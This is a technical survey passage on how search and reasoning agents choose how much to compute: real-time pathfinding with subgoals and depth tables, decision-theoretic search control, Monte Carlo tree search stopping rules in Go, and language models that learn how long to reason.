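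In the eight-state example, suppose the two corridors are the two regions. The route from D to G enters the lower corridor at E, so E is the subgoal. The heuristic distances to E from D, C, B and A are 4, 3, 2 and 1, all exact because the wall does not lie between those states and E. An agent that searches one step ahead walks to E and then to G in seven moves, using seven expansions. With the subgoal, the optimal search depth is 1 in every state.

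On the large maps, adding subgoals to fixed-depth LRTA* made the paths about five times better and cut the expansions per move by a factor of about a thousand. Choosing the depth from a table helped much less. When both agents used depth tables, the one with subgoals still needed about a thousand times fewer expansions, but its paths were only twice as good. Depth selection can therefore partly compensate for poor heuristic estimates, but it requires a lot of search.

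The next table shows how much depth selection adds once the agent has subgoals. PR LRTA* (Path Refinement LRTA*) was the best real-time method before this study. It runs LRTA* on a coarse map and fills in the details with a small A* search. PRA* (Partial Refinement A*) also uses a coarse map, but it plans the whole route on that map before the first move.

| Method | Expansions per move | Extra path length |
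|---|---|---|
| Subgoals, fixed depth 1 | 1 | 10.2% |
| Subgoals, fixed depth 3 | up to 25 | 5.7% |
| Subgoals and depth table, cap 20 | 1.5 on average | 5.8% |
| Subgoals and depth table, practically no cap | 1.03 on average | 6.1% |
| PR LRTA* | 15.1 on average | 16.1% |
| PRA* | 10.8 on average | 0.1% |
| A* | 119.8 on average | 0% |

Adding a depth table to subgoals cut the extra path length from 10.2% to 6.1% with almost no additional search on average. Compared with a fixed depth of 3, it avoided most of the search and found paths of nearly the same length. But these savings are averages, and a strict limit on each move applies even to the agent's deepest search. When Bulitko and colleagues ranked the methods under such a limit, subgoals with a fixed depth ranked first at every limit up to 753 expansions. Adaptive depth is therefore more useful when many units share one time budget,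 as in a game, than when each move has its own strict deadline.

PRA* finds better paths than any of the real-time methods, but it needed up to 3,454 expansions for a single move, and this maximum grows with map size. A* needed 88,138 expansions for one move, which its average doesn't show.

Unlike depth selection, using subgoals can keep LRTA* from reaching the goal. An agent heading for a subgoal in the next region may stray into a third region whose stored subgoal lies back where it came from, and so go in circles. Bulitko and colleagues made the agent switch to the final goal whenever it revisited a cell, usually with the depth set to the cap.

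### The price of the tables

These tables must be computed for each map before an agent can use them. The table shows the trade-off for an average 512 × 512 map with subgoals and a depth cap of 20.

| Rounds of merging | Region pairs | Computing time | Average expansions per move | Extra path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.1 million | 13 hours | 1.5 | 5.8% |
| 4 | 860,000 | 3 hours | 3.2 | 5.9% |
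| 5 | 150,000 | 1 hour | 41.3 | 53.5% |
| 6 | 31,000 | 24 minutes | 104.4 | 131.5% |
| 7 | 6,400 | 10 minutes | 169.3 | 128.4% |

Tables that take 13 hours to compute save that much time within about four hours of pathfinding. The closest PR LRTA* setting gives paths of the same quality but takes 131 microseconds per move, compared with 31 with the tables. The 100 microseconds saved per move add up to 13 hours after about 470 million moves, which take the agent with the tables about four hours. For other settings, this break-even time ranged from 1.4 to 27 hours.

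The setting with 1.03 expansions per move needs far more precomputation, an estimated 73 days per map. It also needs an additional table of optimal depths for the final goal, which the agent uses when it detects that it is going in circles. If the saving per move is similar, making up for that time would take about three weeks of nonstop pathfinding. The setting with less precomputation finds slightly better paths with about half an expansion more per move, so it is the better choice for almost any use.

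### What replaced the tables

Part of the same group soon dropped depth selection and kept the subgoals. Their new algorithm, kNN LRTA*, gets its subgoals from solved problems instead of regions. Bulitko and Björnsson (2009), in *kNN LRTA*, reported that on eight game maps it used about nine times less memory than the 2008 method and found paths 9% worse. Bulitko, Björnsson and Lawrence (2014), in *Case-Based Subgoaling in Real-Time Heuristic Search for Video Game Pathfinding*, first published in 2010, developed the algorithm further and listed three problems with the older tables. The tables need an entry for every pair of regions, so the regions have to be large, and large regions can contain heuristic depressions of their own. They also need a record of which region each cell belongs to, which can take as much memory as the map. The third problem is that the merging procedure is difficult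 to program.

Before the game starts, kNN LRTA* solves thousands of random problems with A* and compresses each path into a few subgoals. Each subgoal is the farthest cell on the path that the compression routine finds an agent can reach by hill-climbing from the start or the previous subgoal. A hill-climbing agent looks only at neighbouring cells and stops if none has a lower heuristic value. For the path from D to G in the eight-state example, the only subgoal is again E. Hill-climbing from D reaches E, but on the way to F it gets stuck at B, because B looks closer to F than either of its neighbours does.

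During play, the agent looks for a stored path that starts near its position and ends near its goal, checks by hill-climbing that it can get on and off that path, and follows the subgoals. Where hill-climbing can reach a target, LRTA* with one step of search provably reaches it without visiting any state twice, though not always by the shortest path. The 2008 method adjusted the search depth to the distance to the goal, while kNN LRTA* fixes the depth at one step and places the subgoals close enough for one step to be sufficient.

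The 2014 paper tested both on four maps from the game *Counter-Strike: Source*, with 9 to 13 million open cells each. It also tested Time-Bounded A*, which spreads a single A* search over many moves and lets the agent start moving before the search is complete.

| Method | Precomputation per map | Time per move | Extra path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN LRTA*, 10,000 stored paths | 13 hours | 7.6 µs | 6,852% |
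| kNN LRTA*, 40,000 stored paths | 52 hours | 6.9 µs | 621% |
| kNN LRTA*, 60,000 stored paths | 77 hours | 6.4 µs | 12.8% |
| 2008 subgoal tables | 90 hours | 3.9 µs | 820% |
| Time-Bounded A*, 100 expansions per move | none | 118 µs | 65% |
| A* | none | 208 µs | 0% |

With 60,000 stored paths, kNN LRTA*'s database also took 57 times less memory than the 2008 tables. Its paths get much worse when the database is too small, because the agent more often finds no suitable stored path and has to head for the distant goal with one step of search. A deeper search might help in those cases, but the study didn't test this. Even the 2008 method expanded only the agent's current cell in this comparison, so the results don't show whether selecting the depth helps.

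In later work, Lawrence and Bulitko (2010) proposed another method based on a subgoal database (*Taking Learning Out of Real-Time Heuristic Search for Video-Game Pathfinding*), and Bulitko, Rayner and Lawrence studied how to build the collection of solved problems (*On Case Base Formation in Real-Time Heuristic Search*).

Outside video games, planning research has mostly moved away from real-time search. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) notes that all the leading search algorithms in classical planning, which deals with fully known problems with no randomness, use best-first search. These algorithms keep a list of promising states and always expand the best one, instead of moving an agent step by step. Researchers also put much effort into better heuristics. *Beyond Single-Step Updates* (2025), for example, trains a neural network to estimate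 the cost of reaching the goal and corrects each estimate using the best state on the frontier of a limited search.

Tables built for a particular map also assume that the map can be studied beforehand and stays largely the same. *Achieving Goals Quickly Using Real-time Search* tested LSS-LRTA* in video games where the world changes by itself and the agent plans while it moves. The agents did better when they planned after every action or adjusted their lookahead size as they went, and correcting the heuristic's bias during the trip could also help.

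## Estimating during the search whether more search will pay

The depth tables and the decision tree fix the search depth before the agent starts searching in a state. An agent can instead search a little, check how close the competing actions are and how wrong its estimates have been, and calculate whether further search is worth the time. This method applies the value of computation directly and needs no table for the map, but the agent has to forecast quickly how its estimates will change.

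### MGSS* and DTA*

Russell and Wefald's Othello program MGSS* repeats a short loop. It calculates the net value of each available search step, takes the step with the highest value, and stops when no step has a positive value. Then it plays the move with the best estimate. For a step that extends the search below a move other than the current favourite, the expected benefit is

$$\int_{v}^{\infty} p(x)\,(x-v)\,dx$$

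where v is the favourite's value and p(x) is the probability density of the other move's value after the step. Only results above v count, because only they would change the choice. For a step below the favourite itself, the formula counts results that drop it below the second-best move. The program gets these probabilities from statistics on Othello positions.

Many search steps can't change the choice of move, and the program can discard them without calculating an integral. Suppose the favourite is worth 5, and another move is worth 3 because the opponent has two replies to it, worth 3 and 4 to the program. Searching below the first reply can raise the move's value to 4 at most, and searching below the second can't raise it, so MGSS* skips both. But if both replies turned out to be worth 6, the move would be the best one. The program can miss this because it takes two steps to find out,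 and the single-step assumption values each step as if it were the last.

*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013; first presented in 1990) improved the program by letting it examine the opponent's replies one at a time. The new version and a standard alpha-beta search two moves deep, using the same evaluation function, each won eight games, but the new version examined 9,280 positions and alpha-beta examined 44,866. Against a search six moves deep, the new version won six games to two and examined 76,371 positions, while alpha-beta examined 4,640,323, about 61 times as many. Eight games are too few to show which program plays better, and the position counts leave out the time the program spends choosing its steps.

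DTA* (Decision-Theoretic A*) applies the same idea to a single agent looking for a low-cost path. Prasangsit's (1999) summary of Russell and Wefald's book *Do the Right Thing* (1991) explains the reasoning. If the heuristic is consistent, more search can only raise an action's estimated cost. Searching below the other actions therefore can't make them look better than the current favourite, so DTA* searches only below the favourite. Its choice changes only if the favourite's estimate rises above the second-best one. For that to happen, every frontier state below the favourite whose g + h is lower than the second-best estimate has to rise above it. DTA* first expands the state least likely to do so, usually the one with the lowest g + h, so that it finds out early if the choice won't change. It stops when no expansion is worth the time it takes.

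DTA* also assumes that the areas below different actions never overlap, which is false on most maps. In state C of the eight-state example, a search below the move to D soon comes back through C to B. DTA* also needs training data on how often and by how much estimates change with further search.

Bulitko and colleagues later called the gains in puzzles and pathfinding "reasonable but unexciting". They blamed inaccurate forecasts and the time the calculation takes. They added that puzzles offer few moves per state, so the agent can't eliminate much of the search early. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, Ethan Burns found that DTA* did poorly against LSS-LRTA*, which uses one search area for all actions.

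### Correcting the estimates: Dynamic f̂

Later work kept the idea of DTA* but built it on LSS-LRTA*, starting from an algorithm called Dynamic f̂. *Achieving Goals Quickly Using Real-time Search*, by Scott Kiesel, Burns and Wheeler Ruml, describes this algorithm and measures success by goal achievement time, the time from the start of planning until the agent reaches the goal. Planning while the agent moves does not add to this time. For A*, it is the sum of planning and travel time.

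Dynamic f̂ makes two changes to LSS-LRTA*, one of which is that the agent searches for as long as its current actions last. If it has committed to five moves, it can search five times as long as it could during one move, and the longer search often gives it a longer path to commit to next.

The second change corrects the heuristic. An admissible estimate is usually too low, so the agent measures by how much. Each time it expands a state, it compares the state's g + h with that of its best successor. The two would be equal if the heuristic were perfect. The average difference, ε, is the error per move, and the corrected estimate is

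$$\hat f(s) = g(s) + h(s) + \varepsilon\, m(s)$$

where m(s) is the estimated number of moves from s to the goal. If a state is five moves away, the heuristic gives 10 moves from there to the goal, and ε is 0.5, the corrected total is 5 + 10 + 5 = 20. When the agent passes a frontier state's value back to an earlier state, it uses the frontier state's m, because the cost up to the frontier is exact.

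The corrected estimates can be too high, but the agent still reaches the goal in any finite problem where LSS-LRTA* does. If the agent stayed in one region forever, the stored values there would stop changing and every measured error would fall to zero. The algorithm would then become LSS-LRTA*, which is known to leave such a region.

### When to pause

Dynamic f̂ always starts moving as soon as its search time is up. O’Ceallaigh and Ruml (2015), in *Metareasoning in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, let the agent stay where it is and go on searching, if the problem has an action, such as waiting, that leaves the state unchanged. The agent compares its leading action with a rival as follows:

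1. Describe what it believes about each action's true cost by a normal distribution. The mean is f̂, and the standard deviation, or spread, is ε × m for the frontier state the action leads to.
2. Estimate how much farther it could search during the pause. This is the number of expansions the pause allows, divided by the average number of expansions between generating a state and expanding it.
3. Work out how far each estimate is likely to move as a result, again as a normal distribution around the present f̂.
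4. Calculate the expected benefit B, which is the average of max(0, x − y), where x is the leading action's future estimate and y is the rival's.
5. Pause if B is greater than the length of the pause. Otherwise start moving.

Suppose the leading action has an estimate of 20 and the rival 22, and each future estimate has a spread of 3. The difference between them has a mean of 2 and a spread of √(3² + 3²) = 4.24. The order has a 32% chance of reversing, and when it does the rival is better by 2.75 on average, so B is about 0.32 × 2.75 = 0.88. The agent should pause if a pause takes 0.5 time units, which is less than B, and start moving if a pause takes 1.

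B would be 1.69 if the two estimates were equal and 0.15 if they were 6 apart. With the original gap of 2 but a spread of only 1, it would be 0.05. So the agent pauses when the estimates are close and likely to change.

### Which way the formula should run

The third step is easy to get wrong. Before the pause, the agent is uncertain about the true cost, and its estimate moves as search resolves part of that uncertainty. With no search, the estimate doesn't change, so its spread should be zero. If the search reaches the goal, the estimate becomes the true cost, so its spread should equal the full present uncertainty. The variance (the square of the spread) of the future estimate should therefore be the present variance multiplied by the share of the remaining distance that the search would cover.

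O'Ceallaigh and Ruml's printed formula multiplies by one minus that share, which is the uncertainty left after the search. *When to Commit to an Action in Online Planning and Search* (Gu, Ruml and colleagues, 2022) gives the correct formula, which multiplies by the share itself. The difference can reverse the decision. In the table, both actions have a current spread of 5, from ε = 0.5 and 10 remaining moves, and their estimates are again 20 and 22.

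| Share of the remaining distance covered | Spread, 2015 formula | B | Spread, corrected | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 1.93 | 0 | 0 |
| 36% | 4 | 1.40 | 3 | 0.88 |
| 64% | 3 | 0.88 | 4 | 1.40 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.93 |

At a share of 36%, and with a pause of 1 time unit, the agent would pause under the 2015 formula and move under the corrected one. No pause can be worth more than 1.93, the value of perfect information, and the 2015 formula assigns nearly that value to a very short pause. If the program in the experiments used that formula, the agent paused far more readily than it should according to the theory.

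That may even have helped, because the rule looks only one pause ahead and, like other one-step rules, tends to stop too early. O'Ceallaigh and Ruml call their normal distributions "remarkably poor" approximations and are surprised that their algorithms work as well as they do.

### Results on maps and benchmarks

O'Ceallaigh and Ruml first tried the rule on four handmade maps. The agent moves in four directions, uses a heuristic that ignores walls, and can do 10 expansions in the time one move takes. In "nested cups", walls form one dead end inside another. In "wall", a single obstacle blocks the way. In "slalom", a winding path lies in the direction of the goal, but a quicker route runs around the outside. The "uniform" map is 1,200 by 1,200 cells, with small obstacles everywhere. The table gives goal achievement times. Mo'RTS is the full method, which also decides how many moves to commit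 to.

| Map | A* | Greedy, one step ahead | LSS-LRTA* | Dynamic f̂ | Dynamic f̂ with pauses | Mo'RTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested cups | 166 | 3,108 | 3,500 | 5,322 | 970 | 241 |
| Wall | 102 | 241 | 523 | 717 | 101 | 140 |
| Slalom | 177 | 1,974 | 382 | 638 | 161 | 161 |
| Uniform | 29,578 | 2,999 | 3,195 | 2,997 | 2,997 | 2,997 |

On the cups map, the pausing agent waited 255 times and reached the goal 5.5 times sooner than Dynamic f̂. On the slalom, it needed only six pauses to find the outside route. On the uniform map, it never paused after the first search, which counts as a pause for every algorithm, while A* spent 27,180 time units working out which of many nearly equal paths was the shortest. The agent thus paused to search further only on the maps where doing so helped.

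Dynamic f̂ itself did worse than LSS-LRTA* on the cups, the wall and the slalom. As the agent found that its heuristic was too low, ε rose, and a large ε makes states that seem close to the goal more attractive. With the pausing rule, a large ε also widens the spreads, so the agent becomes more cautious when its heuristic is unreliable.

These maps were designed to favour pausing, and O'Ceallaigh and Ruml switched off variable search time for them. They switched it on in four larger tests, where the agent could do between 100 and a million expansions per unit of action time. In the 15-puzzle, the pausing rule helped markedly. On a map from the game *Dragon Age: Origins*, the heuristic was accurate, A* was hard to beat, and pausing helped slightly when the agent had time for few expansions. In a platform game, pausing made no difference. In a traffic game, the rule never applied because the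 obstacles keep moving while the agent stands still, so no action leaves the state unchanged.

The rule can also fail where an agent most needs it. Suppose an agent starts at A in the eight-state example and expands one state per search. The two moves tie at 4, and one leads into the dead end. If the agent takes that move, g + h stays at 4 through A, B and C, so the agent measures no error, and its spreads and the quantity B are zero. It sees its first error at D, after walking the whole dead end. γ-Trap failed at A for the same reason.

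### How many moves to commit to

After a search, the agent must also decide how much of its planned path to follow before it plans again. LRTA* takes one step, while LSS-LRTA* follows the path to the search frontier. An agent that follows only a few steps can change its path sooner, but it repeats much of the previous search. Following more steps leaves more time for the next search, but the agent chose the last of those steps after searching almost nothing beyond them.

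*Achieving Goals Quickly Using Real-time Search* reports that, in a platform game, committing to single steps and varying the search time both beat committing to whole paths with a fixed amount of search. With straight-line distance in place of the game's accurate heuristic, only the versions with variable search time solved all 25 test levels, while others solved as few as 13. Dynamic f̂ also reached the goal sooner than A* in the platform game, the 15-puzzle and the traffic game. On the *Dragon Age* map, A* was fastest at every speed tested.

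Mo'RTS uses the same benefit B to choose the length of each commitment. The agent checks the states on its planned path in order and ends the commitment at the first one where B exceeds the time needed to search the dropped part of the path again. O'Ceallaigh and Ruml admit that this comparison is unsatisfactory, because the agent can repeat that search while it moves and may lose no time. Without pauses, this rule did poorly on the slalom (4,794, against 638 for Dynamic f̂) but beat every other algorithm in the traffic game. With both rules, Mo'RTS matched the better of the two in all four larger tests.

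Gu and colleagues compare two ways of using the same search time. If the agent commits to its leading action now, it can search below that action until the action ends. If it waits, it divides its search among all its options until the current action ends, and then searches below whichever looks best. In their example, the current action lasts for another 5 expansions and the next one will take 10. The leading action has two continuations with estimated costs of 3 and 5, and the rival has two with 4 and 6.

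- Committing gives each of the leader's continuations 7.5 expansions. The expected cost of the better one is then 2.93.
- Waiting gives each continuation of the chosen action 6.25 expansions. The expected cost is 2.96 below the leader and 3.98 below the rival. If the leader has a 70% chance of staying ahead, the average is 3.27.

The agent should therefore commit. Those costs come from applying the formula for the lower of two normal variables to the paper's distributions. The paper gives 3.2 and 3.43, which lead to the same decision, but the expected value of the lower variable can't be above 3, the lower of the two averages.

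The method is biased against waiting. The agent would switch to the rival only if the rival's estimate had dropped below the leader's, but even then the calculation uses the rival's present estimate of 3.98. If all actions take equally long, the method can favor waiting only when the rival's expected cost is already lower than the leader's would be after committing. The bias follows from the simplifying assumption that estimates at different times are independent.

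Gu and colleagues tested Flexible Action Commitment Search on maps with "tar pits", cells with a very high path cost to leave, which the heuristic does not include. When small pits lay near the start, agents that committed to many actions at once often ended up in one. When a large pit lay near the goal, agents that had built up a long search while crossing the open ground could detect it in time. On maps with both kinds of pit, the flexible agent committed to few actions at a time at first and to more in the open, and it avoided both. These maps were contrived to require both short and long commitments, and the comparison leaves out Mo'RTS, the obvious competing method.

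### Choosing where to search

An agent can also use the same beliefs to decide which state to expand next. *Real-Time Planning as Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Mitchell, Ruml and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Nancy algorithm, which does this. The number of expansions per move stays fixed, but the agent may search much deeper below one action than below another.

Most real-time algorithms expand the frontier state with the lowest estimated total cost, which can waste effort on an action the agent already understands well. Suppose the leading action has an estimated cost of 20 with a standard deviation of 1, and its rival has an estimate of 22 with a standard deviation of 4. The risk of choosing the leader now is the average amount by which the rival might turn out to be better, which is 0.83. If one expansion halves the variance of an action's estimate, expanding below the leader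 lowers the risk only to 0.81, while expanding below the rival lowers it to 0.45. Nancy makes this comparison before each expansion and expands below the action that leaves the least risk. Search here reduces the remaining uncertainty about the true cost, so a formula like the one from 2015 is correct.

The agent also needs a rule for combining beliefs about different continuations. Joseph Pemberton and Korf showed in 1994 that the move with the lowest sum is not always the best. In their example, one move leads to continuations with known costs of 0.79 and 0.99, and another leads to two that cost 0.86 each. Every continuation ends in a choice between two last steps, each costing anything from 0 to 1. The first move has the lowest sum, but its expected total cost is 1.066, compared with 1.06 for the second. The second move is better because the agent can choose among four last steps that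 all follow the same known cost.

Mitchell and colleagues tested a rule that fully accounts for such later choices by assuming that the agent will know all the true costs when it makes them. It was best when only one level of the tree remained unknown. It did badly in longer problems, probably because an agent learns much less than that between moves. Nancy therefore uses a cruder rule that gives each state the belief of its most promising continuation.

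On random trees 100 moves deep, expanding states by risk gave the lowest-cost paths whenever the agent had 10 or more expansions per move. On 100 15-puzzles, Nancy beat LSS-LRTA* with 30 or more expansions but did poorly with three. With 1,000 expansions, its solutions exceeded the optimal cost by 65% as much, on average, as those of an otherwise identical agent that expanded states in A*'s order.

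All these comparisons count expansions, not time. Nancy stores each belief as 100 possible values, so calculating the risk between two actions can require 10,000 pairs of values for each expansion it considers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest doing several expansions per calculation or finding a faster approximation. Neither they nor Gu and colleagues show that the rules would still perform better if the calculations counted against the agent's search time.

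## Game programs and language models that vary their search effort

Programs that play board games vary their search effort too, and so do some language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Descriptions of these systems often run together three quantities:

- the depth of one branch, meaning how many moves the program looks ahead along one line of play
- the total search for one move, in positions, simulations or seconds
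- the length of the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers, in tokens

Lookahead depth, d, is the depth of a branch. The total amount of search largely determines d, because a program with more time can look further ahead, although it may search more branches instead. A language model's written reasoning need not involve future states at all, as when a model uses 2,000 tokens to solve an equation.

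### Depth along one line of play

Chess programs count depth in plies, single moves by one player. Nearly all of them use iterative deepening, searching to depth 1, then 2, then 3, until time runs out. The repetition adds little work because each extra ply multiplies the number of positions. If the factor is 6, all the shallower searches together take only a fifth as much work as the last one. The shallow searches also speed up the deeper ones. Alpha-beta pruning skips far more branches when it examines the best move first, and the previous search shows which move that probably is.

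Stopping every line at the same ply causes errors when a line ends in the middle of an exchange. Suppose the last move is queen takes pawn, and another pawn guards the captured one. The program is then a pawn ahead, but the opponent's next move wins the queen, worth about nine pawns, and leaves the program eight behind. Quiescence search avoids this by searching captures only, or captures and checks, from each frontier position until the position is quiet, and then evaluating it. The player to move may decline to capture, so the search doesn't assume that players make losing captures.

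Extensions add plies to particular lines. Programs often extend checks because they leave few legal replies and so take little work to follow. A singular extension applies when one move is much better than all the alternatives, since the value of the position then depends on that move alone. To apply reductions, the program sorts the moves by how promising they look, searches the later ones less deeply, and repeats a search at full depth if a reduced move does unexpectedly well. ProbCut, which Michael Buro published in 1995, drops a whole subtree when a shallow search of it gives a poor enough result.

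These rules are simpler and faster than the probability calculations in MGSS*. They also make an engine's stated depth only nominal, so a "depth 15" search in the study of online chess players would have followed some lines well past 15 plies and cut others short.

### Dividing the time between moves

In tournament chess the clock covers many moves or the whole game, so a program can save time on an easy move and use it later. *Learning to Stop* (Lan, Tsai and colleagues, 2020) classifies time-control methods by when they decide how long to search. Static methods divide the time before the game starts, and semi-static methods choose an amount just before each search. In 2000, Levente Kocsis and two colleagues trained a neural network to predict a search depth for each position, much as the decision tree did in pathfinding. The network must be retrained whenever the total thinking time changes,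 and the program can't revise the predicted depth once the search shows that the position is harder than it looked.

Dynamic methods decide how long to search while the search is running. A popular one for Monte Carlo tree search is STOP, by Hendrik Baier and Mark Winands. Programs that use Monte Carlo tree search usually play the move with the most simulations, so STOP ends the search when the runner-up couldn't catch the leader even if it got all the remaining simulations. Suppose the limit is 1,600, and after 1,000 simulations the leader has 810 and the runner-up 150. The other 600 would bring the runner-up to only 750, so the search can end. STOP never changes the chosen move, but it can't end a search before half the allowed simulations are done.

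### Learning when a tree search can stop

The strongest Go programs of the past decade combine Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network that suggests promising moves and estimates the value of each position. The network is often right without any search. Lan and colleagues gave such a program 6,400 simulations per move in 19 × 19 Go. In more than 62% of positions, the program's top choice after one simulation never changed. On average, its choice settled after 692 simulations.

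Dynamic Simulation MCTS uses two additional neural networks to predict whether the search has settled. They are trained on searches run to the full limit, with each stage of each search labelled. A stage is labelled uncertain if the leading move at that stage, or at any later one, is worse than the final best move by more than a small tolerance. One network takes only the position as input, and the program runs it before searching. The other also takes the state of the search, including how the simulations are spread over the moves, the estimated value of each move, and how both changed in the latest half of the search so far. The program runs this network at a few checkpoints and stops searching if the predicted uncertainty is below a threshold.

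Lan and colleagues mainly tested the method in NoGo, a variant of Go that forbids captures. They played it against the same program with a fixed number of simulations per move, so a win rate of 50% means equal strength.

| Maximum simulations | Checkpoints | Average simulations used | Opponent's simulations | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | before the search | 801 | 1,600 | 49% |
| 1,600 | before the search, 800 | 591 | 1,600 | 48.5% |
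| 4,000 | before the search, 800, 1,600 | 1,460 | 1,600 | 61.5% |
| 6,400 | before the search, 400, 800, 1,600 | 2,453 | 6,400 | 46.5% |

The third row is the best evidence that adapting the search helps. The program used slightly less search than its opponent on average and still won 61.5% of the games, so the gain came from using simulations on the right moves. The last row also supports this, since a program with a fixed 2,400 simulations won only 34% against the same opponent. These figures count simulations, not time, but a check takes about as long as a few simulations, so the difference is small. The savings were smaller in 9 × 9 Go, where the program used about two-thirds of the simulations with one checkpoint during the search and won at least 46.5% of its games.

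As with the decision tree, the labels treat the deepest search as correct, so the networks can't detect positions that the full search also gets wrong.

### Predicting the rest of the search

Ye, Abbeel and Gao (2022), in *Spending Thinking Time Wisely*, decide when to stop searching without training extra networks. Early simulations spread widely over the moves and later ones concentrate on the best, so the share of simulations each move receives changes even when the search finds nothing new. This makes stable shares a poor stopping rule on their own, and Ye and colleagues correct for it with "virtual expansions". Let N be the full number of simulations and k the number done so far.

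1. Keep the current value estimate of every move fixed.
2. Distribute the remaining N − k simulations with the usual selection formula, but only on paper, without evaluating any new position.
3. Calculate each move's share of all N simulations.
4. Compare these shares with the ones predicted in the same way after k/2 simulations.
5. If the differences add up to less than 0.1 and at least a fifth of N is done, stop and use the predicted shares. Otherwise continue.

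The second step is fast because it skips the neural network evaluations, which take most of the time in a normal search. Ye and colleagues proved that if N is large enough and the difference in step 5 is below some tolerance, the predicted shares are very likely to be within three times that tolerance of the shares from a full search.

They tested the method in 9 × 9 Go against the program GNU Go. The rows with a limit of 400 or more use a stronger neural network than the others.

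| Method | Maximum simulations | Average used | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed search | 150 | 150 | 75% |
| Lan and colleagues' method | 150 | 97 | 60% |
| Virtual expansions | 150 | 76 | 71% |
| Fixed search | 400 | 400 | 84.5% |
| Fixed search | 800 | 800 | 85.9% |
| Virtual expansions | 800 | 431 | 85.0% |

Ye and colleagues had to build their own version of the method by Lan and colleagues, and its settings may not have been the best for this test. The gain over a fixed search is also less clear than it appears from the savings. With the stronger network, a fixed search of 400 simulations did almost as well as the adaptive one with 431, and the difference of half a percentage point is too small to distinguish from chance over a few hundred games. Doubling the search hardly helped with that network, so an adaptive method had little to gain.

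The results are better in video games. On five Atari games, the adaptive agent averaged 13 to 16 simulations per move. It scored below a fixed search of 50 simulations in all five games but above a fixed search of 30 in four. In Pong it scored 18.8 with an average of 13 simulations, while fixed searches scored 2.0 with 10, 12.5 with 30 and 19.7 with 50.

Like the one-step rule, this rule can stop too early, because values that do not change between k/2 and k simulations may change with the next one.

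### Controllers that choose how much to imagine

A stopping rule can also be learned from reward. In *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization* (Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues, 2017), an agent pilots a spaceship that fires its thrusters once and then drifts for 11 time steps past up to five planets towards its mothership. Before firing, the agent can try up to ten thrusts in a model of the scene. After each trial, a component called the manager decides whether to run another or fire. Its training penalizes it for missing the mothership and for each trial it runs.

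The manager learned to use more trials in harder scenes. The sum of its two penalties was 15% lower than with the best fixed number of trials when it had a perfect model, and 11% lower with a learned model, both medians over a range of penalties per trial. Letting it also choose between an accurate model and a less accurate one with a smaller penalty helped little, since only 9% of those agents beat the best fixed number. Each trial covers the whole flight, so the manager varies the total amount of search but not its depth.

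Pascanu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Learning model-based planning from scratch*, extended the idea to tasks that take several actions, where depth matters. They compared three ways of choosing the state from which to imagine the next action. A one-step agent always starts from its real state, and an n-step agent always continues from the last state it imagined. A tree agent chooses between the two each time, so it can follow one path and then go back and try another. In the eight-state example, a one-step agent at A sees only B and E, and an n-step agent has to follow one corridor, but a tree agent could look into both.

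On the spaceship task, the n-step agent did better than the one-step agent, and the tree agent did best, especially when it could imagine more steps. When Pascanu and colleagues raised the penalty for imagining, the one-step agent imagined less and eventually not at all, and its errors grew. In small mazes with several possible goals, the tree agent's average reward was about 25% closer to the optimum than that of the other two. That experiment was preliminary and gave the agents a perfect model of the maze. When two paths overlapped, the tree agent also had to imagine the shared part twice, because it could return only to its real state.

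### Language models that choose how long to reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. The best number of steps depends on the question. On 500 competition mathematics problems, *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that the best length ranged from about 1,000 tokens at the easiest level to 7,500 at the hardest. Longer reasoning can also reduce accuracy. With no length imposed, the model R1-32B was right 54.2% of the time when it wrote 6,000 to 8,000 tokens, but 47.3% when it wrote 12,000 to 16,000. Accuracy also fell, from 53.8% to 48.2%, when the experimenters forced the length, which suggests that the drop doesn't occur only because harder questions draw longer answers.

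*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that models reason too long on easy questions and not long enough on hard ones. Models that don't reason can do better than reasoning models on easy questions, and both kinds fail on the most complex ones. Horvitz and Breese's formula similarly assigns the most thought to problems of moderate difficulty.

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, train a model with a reward based on the value of computation:

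$$R = \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, reasoning}) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - c \times \text{tokens}$$

Here P is the probability that the model gives the correct answer, and c is the penalty per token, set to 0.1. For each question the model writes four chains of thought. Training keeps the chains whose reward is above the average of the four and fine-tunes the model on them. The second term is the same for all four chains and cancels, so training doesn't compare reasoning with answering immediately unless one of the chains is empty. It mostly favours short chains, because a chain 30 tokens longer than another earns the same reward only if it makes the correct answer 20 times as likely.

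The next table compares the method with STaR, which trains on chains that lead to correct answers, regardless of their length. Easy questions are those the model could answer without reasoning.

| Model | Method | Accuracy score | Tokens, easy questions | Tokens, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | STaR | 47.4 | 128 | 195 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | De Sabbata and colleagues | 50.1 | 72 | 145 |
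| Llama-3.1-8B | STaR | 61.9 | 129.5 | 202 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | De Sabbata and colleagues | 63.5 | 89 | 139 |

The smaller model learned to adjust the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the question. Its reasoning was half as long on easy questions as on hard ones, compared with two-thirds as long under STaR. The larger model's reasoning was 36% shorter on easy questions than on hard ones under both methods, so it learned to reason less but not more selectively. On a benchmark outside the training data, the larger model used 28% fewer tokens than under STaR but scored lower, 36.4 compared with 40.2.

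More recent methods give the model only a few options for how much to reason. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a small model to start its response with a token that selects no reasoning, short reasoning or long reasoning. On the kind of mathematics problems it was trained for, the average response shrank from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens. On easier school problems outside its training, it used 76% fewer tokens. Its brief answers were more accurate than its long ones, which indicates that it was sorting the problems by difficulty. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, train only that first choice, using about 2% of the training computation of earlier methods. The method in *To Think or Not to Think* samples several answers to each question and adjusts the length only if longer or shorter ones are clearly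 more accurate, so it does not assume that harder questions need longer reasoning.

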